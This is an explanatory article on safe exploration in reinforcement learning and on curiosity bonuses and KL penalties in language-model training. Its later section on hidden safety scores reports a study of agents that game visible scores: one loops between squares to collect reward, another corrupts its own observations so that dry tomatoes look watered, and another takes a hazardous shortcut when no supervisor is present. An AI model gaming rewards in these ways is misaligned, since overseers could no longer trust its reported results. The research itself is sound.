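Thorough exploration can destroy an agent if the environment contains traps, whereas without traps it only takes more time. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with algorithms that assume noise follows a bell curve, which often do only slightly worse when it doesn't. An algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible can fail catastrophically when one isn't, because it was never designed to avoid such mistakes. Moldovan and Abbeel kept the exploration bonus but allowed only plans from which the agent could return to its starting state with at least a probability chosen by the designer.

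## Exploring within safety limits: ActSafe and its successors

ActSafe, a method from 2024, limits where a bonus can take the agent by capping the expected harm, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel required a way back. An ActSafe agent explores for itself instead of leaving exploration to a mentor, as Mentee did, so it must judge which unfamiliar situations are safe enough to enter.

### Reward with a limit on cost

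In this approach the agent receives two separate numbers at each step, a reward and a safety cost. A collision might have a cost of 1, for example. The agent's problem is to

maximize expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer sets for each episode (one run of the task).

Keeping reward and cost separate prevents a large bonus from offsetting harm. Suppose reaching a new place earns a bonus of 5 but involves a fall with a cost of 3. An agent that subtracts costs from rewards gains 2 by falling. Under a cost limit of 1, the agent is not allowed to take the fall, however large the bonus.

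However, the limit applies to an average. If the delivery robot is allowed 0.01 expected falls per trip, it can fall once every 100 trips on average. That may be acceptable if a fall only scratches the robot, but not if it traps the robot.

Many algorithms for this problem meet the safety limit only at the end of training. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) requires the agent to meet it in every episode, including those when the agent is still learning.

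### One uncertainty with two uses

ActSafe works as follows:

1. The agent starts with at least one policy that is known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or from demonstrations.
2. It runs a safe policy and uses the data to train a model of what its actions do. For each state and action, the model gives a prediction and a figure σ for its reducible uncertainty.
3. It scores each candidate policy by the total uncertainty the policy would encounter, which is the exploration bonus.
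4. It also works out a cautious cost for each policy, by assuming the worst outcome that the model considers plausible.
5. Among the policies whose cautious cost is within the limit, it runs the one with the largest bonus, then returns to step 2.

After a set number of episodes the agent drops the bonus and maximizes the task reward, still under the cautious limit.

Searching through every plausible outcome is impractical for large problems, so the version for camera images adds a margin to the predicted cost instead:

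bonus = expected sum of σ

cautious cost = expected sum of (cost + λσ), which must be at most d

The constant λ sets how cautious the agent is. The camera version also discounts later costs, which the following example ignores. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 1, λ is 0.5, and there are three routes to choose from:

| Route | Predicted cost | Total σ (the bonus) | Cautious cost | Allowed? |
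|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Ramp | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Along the top of the stairs | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.6 | No |

The route past the stairs has the largest bonus and a low predicted cost, but the margin of 1.5 puts it over the limit, so the robot takes the ramp. If it learns there how well it steers and brakes, its uncertainty about the stairs might fall to 1.6. The cautious cost of the stairs route would then be 0.9, and the robot could take it. If the new data also raised the predicted cost to 0.6, the cautious cost would be 1.4, which is still over the limit.

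The original argument about exploration bonuses fully applies to ActSafe, because the same model, trained on the agent's own experience, produces both the bonus and the cost estimate. But the cost estimate includes a margin that grows where data are scarce, so the safeguard is strictest where the bonus is largest.

Yarden As and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent's expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also proved that the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach by expanding its set of safe policies step by step. The agent may never find a better policy if reaching it would require trying unsafe ones. Like Mentee, it avoids the fate of the asymptotically optimal agents because it settles for less than the best possible behaviour.

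The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning the truth always lies within a known multiple of σ from the prediction. It also assumes that the environment changes smoothly, so that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Even under these assumptions, exploration may take a long time, because the number of exploratory episodes the proof requires grows at least 64-fold when episode length doubles.

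### With and without the limit

The natural comparison is with OPAX, a method for exploring without any safety limit. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*. It is meant to teach an agent how its whole environment works, so that it can later plan for tasks it has never practised. For each quantity the model predicts, a step earns

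½ × ln(1 + σ²/noise²)

which is an upper limit on the information the agent could gain. When σ equals the noise, the bonus is 0.35 nats, and when σ is three times the noise it is 1.15. Noise alone earns nothing, so a perfect version of this bonus would ignore a noisy television. Nothing in the formula refers to danger.

As and colleagues compared the methods on two small simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright without exceeding an angular speed of 6. In the other, it had to balance a pole on a cart and incurred a cost whenever the cart moved more than 0.5 from the centre. Each agent's model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose error bars widen farther from the data. Each agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan for the task.

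ActSafe had no safety violations while it was learning. OPAX broke the limits, and so did a version of ActSafe that judged safety by the model's best guess, with no allowance for uncertainty. Setting a limit therefore isn't enough, since that version broke it by relying on predictions where it had little data. In the pendulum task, both OPAX and ActSafe covered the range of positions and speeds well, but only ActSafe stayed inside the safety boundary.

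This safety had a price. ActSafe ended up with a lower task reward than either of the unsafe agents.

In the tests with camera images, safety didn't count for the first 200,000 of the agents' 5 million steps. Some such period is hard to avoid, because a neural network with random starting weights can't predict what is dangerous. After that, a simulated robot had to keep its safety cost within 25 per 1,000-step episode while it moved to a goal, pressed a button or pushed a box. LAMBDA, an earlier safe-learning method, earned slightly more reward than ActSafe but had much higher safety costs.

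The bonus still helped under these limits. When As and colleagues made rewards rare, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded the safety limit only once.

In one task, where rewards for balancing a pole were rare, the safety limit even seems to have helped exploration. ActSafe learned the task after 1 million exploratory steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, OPAX spent part of its time in unsafe regions irrelevant to the task. The agent earned its reward in this task by keeping the cart near the centre, which was also safe, but a reward close to the boundary would have favoured OPAX.

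How much caution limits an agent also depends on how well its method can show that places are safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) compares a new method with an older one in a test on Martian terrain. The new method certified 1,979 states as safe, while the older one certified 674. The new method's final policy earned an average reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for the older method's. During exploration, the new method's agent broke no safety limit, and the older method's agent broke one.

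### Falling back on a trusted policy

ActSafe decides before an episode whether a policy is safe enough to run. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the agent start exploring and check at every step whether it should stop. Their method, SOOPER, requires a cautious policy that already keeps to the limit, though it may do the task badly. Before each action, the program calculates

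cost so far + cautious estimate of future cost

The second term assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the trusted policy for the rest of the episode. As in ActSafe, it includes a margin for the model's uncertainty. The agent takes the action if the total is below the limit, and otherwise the trusted policy takes over.

Suppose the limit is 1 and the delivery robot has incurred a cost of 0.3. If the cautious estimate for its next action is 0.5, the total is 0.8 and it may continue. A few steps later, the cost so far is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.7. The total is now 1.1, so the trusted policy takes control. A KL penalty would have discouraged every departure from that policy, whereas this rule lets the agent act freely until the total exceeds the limit.

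The agent practises inside its learned model, where accidents do no harm. A practice run ends as soon as the trusted policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can safely earn more itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed this rule, the agent continued to show a high level of unsafe behaviour in two of their tasks.

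SOOPER also rewards uncertainty and task performance at the same time, while ActSafe explores first and may do the task badly until it has finished exploring. In a cart-and-pole task, the agent learned too little when the uncertainty bonus had a small weight and wasted time exploring when the weight was large.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. The trusted policy came from a simulator that did not match the car exactly. Over five runs, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as the trusted policy and stayed within its safety limit throughout.

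*SafeExplorer* (2026) gives further evidence for intervening during an episode. It compares two standard algorithms, which only penalize falls after they happen, with a method that intervenes when a simulated legged robot is about to get into trouble. On the Go1 robot, the intervening method led to the fewest falls. On another robot, it led to about as many falls as the better standard algorithm but earned 2.3 times the reward. The standard algorithms kept falls within their limits where falling was easy to avoid, but not where the robot needed an intervention.

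A fallback policy can also be weak because it has to take over in states it would never have reached itself. Wendl and colleagues' proof assumes that the trusted policy is cautious from every state, including those that only the exploring agent reaches. But a policy that has driven safely in corridors for years may have no experience of recovering from a skid. If the exploring agent causes one, the fallback has to take over in a situation where it is untested.

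### Paying the agent to stay at the edge

The methods so far reward the highest uncertainty that the limit allows. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) instead reward a target level of uncertainty, which the designer sets high enough to be informative and low enough that the agent can still recover. They train a policy in a simulator and then freeze it so that people can test its behaviour before it operates in the real world. The policy should do its job and also gather data from the edge of the region that the simulator models well.

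If an agent gets the same bonus in every state whose uncertainty is close to the target, it has no reason to move. Suppose the bonus is 1 per step. An agent that stands still on the boundary gets as much per step as one that travels all the way around it, and is less likely to stray off, so the agent learns to stay still. A count-based bonus would fade with repeated visits and push the agent onwards, but this one doesn't fade because both the policy and the uncertainty estimate are frozen.

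The remedy is to pay for movement. If uncertainty is pictured as height on a map, the target level is a contour line around a hill, and the bonus for each step is

α × (movement uphill) + β × (movement along the contour)

Far below the target, α is close to 1 and β is close to 0, so the agent earns its bonus by moving toward higher uncertainty. On the contour, α is 0 and β is 1, so it earns the bonus by moving along the contour. Above the target, α is negative, which rewards the agent for moving back toward lower uncertainty. The bonus depends on steepness as well as direction, so the agent earns more where uncertainty changes quickly.

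The second term is essential because a pure reward for climbing adds up to the difference in height between the start and end of a walk, which is zero on a contour line. Roknilamouki and colleagues proved that, if the agent can follow the contour and loses little task reward by doing so, the best policy that stays on the contour has to keep moving.

In a test of the reward, the agent was a point moving across a flat map with a region that the simulator modelled badly. The agent circled the edge of the region and rarely entered it. When it also had a goal to reach, it spent the first part of each episode circling and then headed for the goal. With the simpler bonus, it stayed around one part of the edge.

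The researchers wrote the uncertainty map by hand, so the test shows how an agent behaves when that map is correct. In environments with three or more dimensions, the contour becomes a surface, and an agent could circle the same loop on it forever.

### A bonus for trajectories that score as safe

*ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies a safety condition to the bonus itself. Its driving system learns from recordings of expert drivers, then improves by proposing eight trajectories for a scene and favouring those with the highest reward. It also predicts what the camera will show next. If those predictions are very uncertain, the trajectory is probably unlike the experts' driving, and it earns a bonus b between 0 and 1.

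A standard formula gives each trajectory a score between 0 and 1 for avoiding collisions, comfort and progress. The reward is

score + 0.5 × b, if the score is above 0.9

score alone, otherwise

A trajectory that scores 0.8 therefore gains nothing from being new. Above the threshold, though, novelty can make up for a lower score. A trajectory with a score of 0.92 and a bonus of 0.3 earns 1.07, more than a perfect trajectory with no bonus.

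The bonus seems to detect new behaviour. In 1,000 scenes on straight roads, changing the expert's speed moved the trajectory by an average of 5.82 metres but earned a bonus of only 0.04. Changing direction moved it by 2.15 metres and earned a bonus of 0.29.

The effect on driving was small, as these average scores out of 100 show:

| Training reward | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 88.50 |
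| Bonus only | 88.53 |
| Score only | 90.19 |
| Score and bonus, threshold 0 | 90.25 |
| Score and bonus, threshold 0.6 | 90.22 |
| Score and bonus, threshold 0.9 | 90.36 |

Most of the improvement came from the score. Adding the bonus with the strictest threshold gained another 0.17 points, which could easily be chance. The results also provide little evidence about whether the safety condition prevents dangerous exploration. About 99 per cent of the system's trajectories scored above 0.6 before this stage of training began, so there was hardly any dangerous driving for the lower thresholds to exclude.

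The score is least reliable for the new kinds of trajectory that get the largest bonuses, because it comes from a simulation in which other road users don't react to the car. That matters little when the car does roughly what the expert did, but if it takes a different route, real drivers might brake or swerve.

Sheng and colleagues also tested the system in a simulator where its actions did affect what happened next. It ranked first of four systems on one set of scenes and second on two others. On the fourth set, based on recordings by the company Waymo, it scored 0.360 out of 1, compared with 0.581 for the best system. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to training on recorded situations, which gave the system little practice at recovering from unusual situations it had caused.

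Predictions can also be uncertain because of noise. A crowded junction is hard to predict however many junctions the system has encountered, so this bonus could send a car towards busy places for the same reason that curious agents watch a noisy television.

### A drive for control

All of these methods need someone to define a safety cost, a target or a score. Mantiuk and colleagues built a grid of lava and ice in which agents with a bonus for empowerment avoided death without any of these, while agents with a bonus for information gain often died.

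Empowerment measures how much information the agent's choice of action carries about the next state. On ordinary floor, the agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and each action has a different, predictable result, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If ice made the result independent of the action, the agent's empowerment there would be zero. If the agent dies, the episode ends and it can no longer control anything.

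The formula for the simpler agent's model suggests why empowerment alone kept it at the starting position. Until the agent has tried an action somewhere, the model assigns every result the same probability. Untried actions therefore have identical predictions, and empowerment is zero. This makes an agent driven only by empowerment pessimistic, because it treats unknown places as uncontrollable. Adding information gain rewards it for exploring them.

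Mantiuk and colleagues also trained agents that learned from images in four simpler kinds of grid, which were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. In predictable grids, agents seeking empowerment settled in open areas far from walls and lava. In random ones, they kept moving to stay in control. Agents seeking information gain, by contrast, did well in predictable grids, but where walls moved at random they kept watching the walls, although in theory this bonus should not reward noise.

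An agent's control over its surroundings is a poor substitute for a safety cost when the agent could harm someone else. For example, a delivery robot that can push people out of its way has more control over where it goes than one that has to wait for them.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

ActSafe, SOOPER and the frontier reward depend on accurate uncertainty estimates, and the driving system depends on a reliable safety score. Both are hardest to check in untested states, because checking them requires data from those states.

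If the robot's model wrongly gave the stairs an uncertainty of 1.5 instead of 3.0, their cautious cost would be 0.85, which is within the limit. The stairs would still have the largest bonus of the three routes, so the robot would take them. With a larger error, such as an uncertainty of 0.2, the stairs would have almost no bonus and the robot would have no reason to explore them. But once it switched to the task reward, it might take them as a short cut with hardly any safety margin.

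Errors of this kind are plausible with neural networks. For camera images, ActSafe measures uncertainty by how much several networks disagree, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that such ensembles can be overconfident between clusters of data. As and colleagues also chose λ by experiment, but the margin is an upper bound only if λ is large enough for the model's actual errors. The proof therefore doesn't automatically apply to this version.

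An extra margin of caution can compensate for some of this. As and colleagues trained an agent in one simulated environment for 300,000 steps, then changed the strength of its motors and the friction of the floor. The agent remained safe after the change when it used the margin and an optimizer designed to stay within limits, but not always without them. The margin sometimes reduced its reward. Wendl and colleagues also found that a larger margin made their agent keep to its limit more consistently, with little loss of reward. Both groups could check that the margin was large enough by measuring whether the agent actually stayed within its limit, but designers cannot do this for a state that nobody has visited.

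The proofs for ActSafe also assume that the cost of each state and action is known, and that only the results of actions are uncertain. Wendl and colleagues extend their proof to a learned cost predictor by adding a margin for the predictor's own uncertainty, which must also be calibrated. Neither margin covers harms that the designers left out of the cost. The agent may be cautious about such a hazard at first because it can't yet predict what will happen there, but once it can, the margin shrinks and the limit no longer keeps the agent away.

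## Curiosity bonuses in language-model training

ActSafe and its successors restrain an exploring agent with a safety cost. Researchers who add a bonus to language-model training usually have no safety cost, so they limit the size of the bonus instead.

Studies of curiosity bonuses in language-model training mostly use tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this training in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far. An action is the next token, a word or part of a word, which is added to the text to make the new state. The reward comes at the end, for example 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Nothing outside the model is random, so the environment has no equivalent of the noisy television, although the model picks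 its own tokens partly at random.

### Why the answers become more alike

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem, often eight. It then gives each answer a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model has two equally good ways to solve a problem, and uses one 40 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent. The common method tends to displace the rare one, because training reinforces it twenty times as often and about 85 per cent of groups of eight answers don't contain the rare one.

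The loss shows up in pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. When Zhang and colleagues extended GRPO training from 120 steps to 260, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.5 to 41.0 per cent, but average pass@k fell from 65.8 to 61.6 per cent. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was more accurate on a single attempt after training, but the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts fell from 94.6 to 82.9 per cent.

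### Rewarding improbable answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for curiosity-driven exploration, reward a model for answers that it finds improbable itself. For an answer of T tokens,

bonus = −(1/T) × sum of ln(probability of each token)

The bonus is about 0.1 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.8 if that probability was 0.45.

A model could collect this bonus by writing gibberish, so Dai and colleagues cap it at a fraction of the task reward:

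total reward = task reward + ω × min(|task reward|/κ, α × bonus)

They set κ to 3 and α to 1. With task rewards of 1 and −1, the capped bonus is at most 1/3. The weight ω falls during training. If it is 1, four typical answers earn the following:

| Answer | Bonus before the cap | Bonus after the cap | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and familiar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Right and unfamiliar | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
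| Wrong and familiar | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Wrong and unfamiliar | 0.8 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

The cap keeps the reward for a wrong answer negative, whereas an uncapped bonus above 1 would make it positive. The cap also removes any incentive to write something very strange, because every answer whose tokens have a typical probability below about 72 per cent earns the same maximum bonus.

With the bonus, confident mistakes lose the most reward and unfamiliar successes gain the most. Dai and colleagues think this is why the model remained more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Under plain GRPO, that difference was present at first but disappeared during training. Keeping it could help a safeguard that relies on the model's confidence to flag likely errors.

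The cap protects less when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose four of the eight answers earn −0.9 and four earn −0.67. The average is −0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so the advantages are −1 and +1. A group with four right and four wrong answers would have the same advantages without any bonus. So when the model cannot solve a problem, GRPO pushes it towards unfamiliar mistakes as hard as it normally pushes it towards right answers.

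The bonus also rewards randomness, the flaw that Schmidhuber noticed in 1991. If a model chooses at random between two equally good wordings, each has a probability of 0.5 and earns a bonus of 0.69 at that token, however often the model has used both. The uncapped bonus at each token, averaged over the model's choices, equals the entropy of those choices, which is a measure of their randomness. The model can therefore raise its bonus by writing more randomly. This is in effect the noisy-television problem, with the model itself producing the noise.

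The falling weight ω is therefore essential. Dai and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and compared four schedules on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Schedule for the weight | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Stays high, then drops abruptly | 50.6 |

The constant bonus produced no gain, and the randomness of the model's output kept fluctuating. The headline result of 50.6 is the best of four schedules, compared on the same benchmarks that the researchers used to report success. The improvements are encouraging but small. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, or 12 more correct answers in 480 attempts. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent.

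*CDE* also uses a different bonus, based on the critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow from the text so far. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads and rewarded the model for text on which the heads disagreed, much as Pathak and colleagues did with forward models. With PPO, sixteen heads raised the average score from 46.5 to 48.6, but two heads raised it by only 0.1. Disagreement fell during training and was higher on new questions than on training questions, as expected if it measures novelty.

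Dai and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear setting, this disagreement approaches a constant times a count-based bonus. If each head trains on a share ζ of the data, the constant is proportional to

√((1 − ζ)/ζ)

which is zero when every head sees all the data. Yet four heads trained on all the data scored 48.5, almost as much as sixteen trained on half of it. The theorem can't explain that gain. The heads may disagree simply because they started with different weights.

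### Counting passages and comparing answers

Dai and colleagues first tried to count answers directly. They converted each answer into a short code, so that similar answers would share a code, and counted how often each code came up. Most answers got the same code or neighbouring ones, so nearly all of them looked familiar.

Zhang and colleagues had more success applying the coin-flip counts of Lobel and colleagues to individual passages. A separate copy of the language model processes each answer. For every token, a small network attached to the copy learns to predict 20 coin flips from the copy's internal state. Passages that lead to rarely seen internal states receive a bonus.

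Unusual mathematical reasoning scored highly, but so did Python code, which the model could not run. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a filter that removes the bonus from code, meaningless repetition and rare characters. Average accuracy was 42.2 per cent with the full method, 40.5 with no bonus and 38.9 with the bonus but no filter. The filter covers only known failures, so it cannot catch new kinds of junk.

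Their cap avoids the problem with groups of wrong answers because it applies to the advantage rather than the reward. The bonus can raise an advantage of 1 to at most 1.5, and an advantage of −1 to at most −0.5. When all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the largest permitted bonus is also zero.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare whole answers. They average the model's internal numbers over all the tokens of an answer to get a vector h, and compute

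bonus = hᵀ (λI + sum of hᵢhᵢᵀ)⁻¹ h

where the sum covers all the answers to the same problem in the current group. Suppose that seven answers have the same vector, the eighth is at right angles to it, all have length 1, and λ is 1. Leaving out an adjustment for the group's average, each of the seven earns 1/8 and the odd one out earns 1/2. The model keeps no record of earlier groups, so an answer can go on earning a high bonus for as long as it stays rare.

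Tuyls and colleagues multiplied this bonus by only 0.01. But when all eight answers are right, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO's formula cancels out the small multiplier. The odd one out in the example would still have an advantage of 2.6. The researchers gave no bonus when all the answers were wrong, because they had found that it hurt performance. It may have hurt because the bonus would again be the only difference, so GRPO would strongly reinforce the most unusual wrong answer.

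These are the three definitions of novelty and the main gains:

| Study | What counts as new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Answers that the current model finds improbable | Average score up from 48.2 to 50.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Passages unlike those seen earlier in training | Average accuracy up from 40.5 to 42.2 |
| Tuyls and colleagues | Answers unlike others to the same problem in the same group | On AIME 2024, 80 attempts solved as much as 256 did after plain GRPO |

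The benchmarks and models differ, so the table doesn't show which bonus is best. All three helped the model find a right answer at least once in many attempts. With Tuyls and colleagues' bonus, the narrowing disappeared, and the trained model did at least as well as the original when given many attempts. The count-based bonus did not always do this. On Spider, it raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 82.9 to 85.6 per cent, still well below the original model's 94.6 per cent.

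### Further from the original model

Tuyls and colleagues also measured how probable the trained models' answers were under the original model. Answers became more probable with plain GRPO and less probable with the bonus. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a bonus leads a language model to give answers that were unlikely before training. The researchers trained without a KL penalty, so nothing directly opposed the drift from the original model.

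Safety training usually relies on text that earlier versions of the same model wrote, so answers that the original model would rarely write are usually rare in the safety data too. But unfamiliar solutions to mathematics problems are mostly harmless, and a program can check the final answer just as reliably when the reasoning is odd. Because the program checks only the answer, the bonus can favour an odd argument over a sound one when both reach the right answer.

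The risk is greater when the checker is a learned model. In a side experiment without training, Tuyls and colleagues used their method to pick protein sequences from a large pool. Another neural network predicted each protein's structure, and the researchers counted a sequence as plausible if that network was confident enough. Picking at random took 240 tries on average to find a plausible sequence, while picking for novelty took fewer than seven. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory. The network may have been right, but searching for unusual sequences is also a good way to find its mistakes. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without a reliable checker while preventing the model from exploiting errors in the reward.

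### Agents that act over many turns

A language model controls an agent by issuing commands and reading the responses. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent types commands to find, clean, heat and move objects. Agents there often repeat a failed command until they run out of steps.

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalized this repetition in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. The agent loses 1/40 of the reward for success whenever it receives an observation it has already seen in the same episode. Every impossible command gets the reply "Nothing happens," so the agent is penalized for each one after the first, even if the commands are different.

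Dupty and colleagues trained two agents for 100 steps with identical settings apart from the penalty, and tested them in 128 episodes in familiar homes and 128 in new ones:

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success in familiar homes | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success in new homes | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Repeated observations in new homes | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different places visited in new homes | 4.87 | 6.88 |

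These are large differences, although they come from one training run per setting and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

A novelty bonus can reward an agent for delaying the end of a task, because each new observation earns more reward. A penalty for repetition avoids this problem because new observations earn nothing. However, negative rewards give the agent a reason to end the episode, as the theory of idealized agents that seek death also predicts. In ALFWorld, the agent can end the episode early only by finishing the task, but on a real computer it might be able to do so by crashing the program.

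The penalty also relies on identical situations producing identical text. If observations included the time of day, they would all be new and the agent could repeat itself without penalty. Dupty and colleagues acknowledge that noisy surroundings would need a different measure of repetition. An agent might also avoid useful checks, such as looking again to confirm that the stove is off, because they produce the same text as before.

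*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage from a novelty bonus. The agent answered questions by searching a small collection of documents. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. One version of the agent earned an extra 0.1 reward whenever it retrieved a set of documents that was new in the current training batch.

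The researchers gave each agent 64 attempts at 100 of these questions. The agent trained on the task reward alone solved five questions that the original model had not, and failed one that the original had solved. The agent trained with the bonus gained four and lost three. The net difference of three questions is too small to show that the bonus did harm, but the bonus didn't help in this test.

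The bonus may have had little to fix, because training on the task reward alone had not narrowed the agent's searches. Over 64 attempts, the original model used about 40 different sequences of searches per question, and the trained agent used about 45. The gain from training came more from how the agent reasoned about the documents than from what it searched for, and this bonus rewarded only what the agent retrieved.

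### Entropy bonuses

An older and simpler method rewards the model for spreading its probability over many possible next tokens. This entropy bonus at each step is

−sum of p × ln p

over all the tokens in the vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the bonus is 0.33 whichever it picks. Dai and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus therefore does nothing to single out a confident mistake. Their own bonus would be 0.1 for the likely token and 2.3 for the unlikely one.

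Long answers make entropy bonuses hard to tune. Zhang and colleagues show that, if the bonus has weight β, the best policy gives each token a probability proportional to

exp(advantage/β)

A bad token has a low probability under this formula, but there are a great many bad tokens. Suppose that the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, that only one is any good at each step, and that the rest have an advantage lower by 1. In an answer of 3,000 tokens, the results would be:

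| Weight β | Chance of a bad token at each step | Chance of at least one in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Less than one in a trillion | Almost zero |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 87% | Almost 100% |

Raising the bonus's weight fourfold takes it from having no effect to making the model produce nonsense. In real text, several tokens are often acceptable and the gaps between good and bad ones vary, so the change would be less sudden. But the bonus still rewards randomness at every step, including the many steps where only one token makes sense.

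### Exploration and hidden safety scores

The five studies of novelty bonuses and repetition penalties measured accuracy, diversity and how much of an environment the agent covered. None compared safety behaviour with and without the bonus or penalty, for example by testing how often the model complied with harmful requests. They also trained small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. The studies therefore can't show whether a bonus weakens a language model's safety training.

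Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured safety, but they used entropy bonuses and prompts to explore rather than novelty bonuses. They converted small grid worlds into text. In some, the agent sees one score while a hidden score measures whether it did what the designers wanted. In one world, the agent can take a shortcut through a hazardous area when no supervisor is present.

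Training Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible score widened the gap between the two scores. Neither entropy bonuses nor prompts to explore solved the problem. Çağatan and Zhao blame too little exploration, arguing that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly and settled on it before they discovered a safer one.

If that is right, better exploration could make an agent safer, but only where the safe behaviour also earns a high visible score. In a boat race, an untrained GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to keep collecting the same reward. It scored about 9, while an agent that completes laps can score about 50, so an agent that explored more would have a good reason to complete laps. In a tomato-watering world, the highest hidden score is about 15 and the highest visible score is about 55. An agent can reach 55 only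 by corrupting its own observations so that dry tomatoes look watered, and the more thoroughly it explores, the more likely it is to find this trick.

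## When the reference policy cancels the bonus

Tuyls and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. A strong enough penalty would have left their bonus with almost no effect.

### The price of a novel response

The best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula. For each response, let p be its probability under the new policy, q its probability under the reference policy, and S its reward plus bonus. Training tries to maximize

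sum of p × S − β × sum of p × ln(p/q)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Now define a policy p* by

p* = q × exp(S/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of q × exp(S/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives S = β ln(p*/q) + β ln Z, and substituting that into the first expression turns it into

β ln Z − β × sum of p × ln(p/p*)

The last sum is the KL divergence between p and p*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so p* is the best policy.

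Suppose two responses earn the same task reward. The familiar one has a reference probability close to 1 and no bonus, while the novel one has a reference probability of one in a million. They become equally likely when exp(bonus/β) is a million, which means that

bonus = β × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8β

The table shows this amount for three penalty weights. It also shows the effect of a bonus of 1/3, the largest that the cap in *CDE* allows when task rewards are 1 and −1.

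| Penalty weight β | Bonus needed to match the familiar response | Effect of a bonus of 1/3 on the novel response's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 28 times higher |
| 0.01 | 0.138 | About 3 × 10^14 times higher |
| 0.001 | 0.0138 | About 10^145 times higher |

With β = 0.1, the bonus needed to overcome the reference policy is larger than the whole reward for a right answer. A bonus of 1/3 only raises the novel response's probability from one in a million to 28 in a million. With β = 0.001, the same bonus would make the model give that response practically every time.

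The bonus needed to offset the reference policy grows with answer length. Suppose two 500-token answers have typical token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 under the reference. The second is less likely by a factor of e^59, so it would need a bonus of 5.9 to make up the difference at β = 0.1, but only 0.059 at β = 0.001.

A response with a reference probability of zero stays impossible however large the bonus, because the formula multiplies by that probability, q. Language models give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare. But the formula describes where training would end up if the model sampled every response often enough, and a one-in-a-million response turns up about once in 125,000 groups of eight responses. The model may therefore never write that response during training, in which case it never receives the bonus.

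The formula also shows that adding a bonus b has the same effect as multiplying the reference probability q by exp(b/β). *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) applies this by multiplying the reference probability by a factor g that exceeds 1 wherever the model's next-token prediction is very uncertain, and then penalizing departures from the reshaped reference. This amounts to a bonus of β ln g, which grows in proportion to β, so a larger β can't cancel it. A cautious designer who raises β will therefore restrain the pursuit of reward but not the exploration.

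### A bonus that changes nothing

The bonuses discussed so far are added directly to the policy's reward. Some methods for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead add the bonus when training the reward model. RLHF often runs in rounds. In each round, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores, and the policy trains on those scores under a KL penalty. The updated policy then generates the pairs for the next round.

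The earlier methods fit the reward model by minimizing

error on the comparisons − κ × best penalized score that any policy could reach

where κ is the weight of the bonus. The second term is meant to produce optimism. Among reward models that fit the data about equally well, it favours those that promise more, which might lead the policy to try responses nobody has compared yet.

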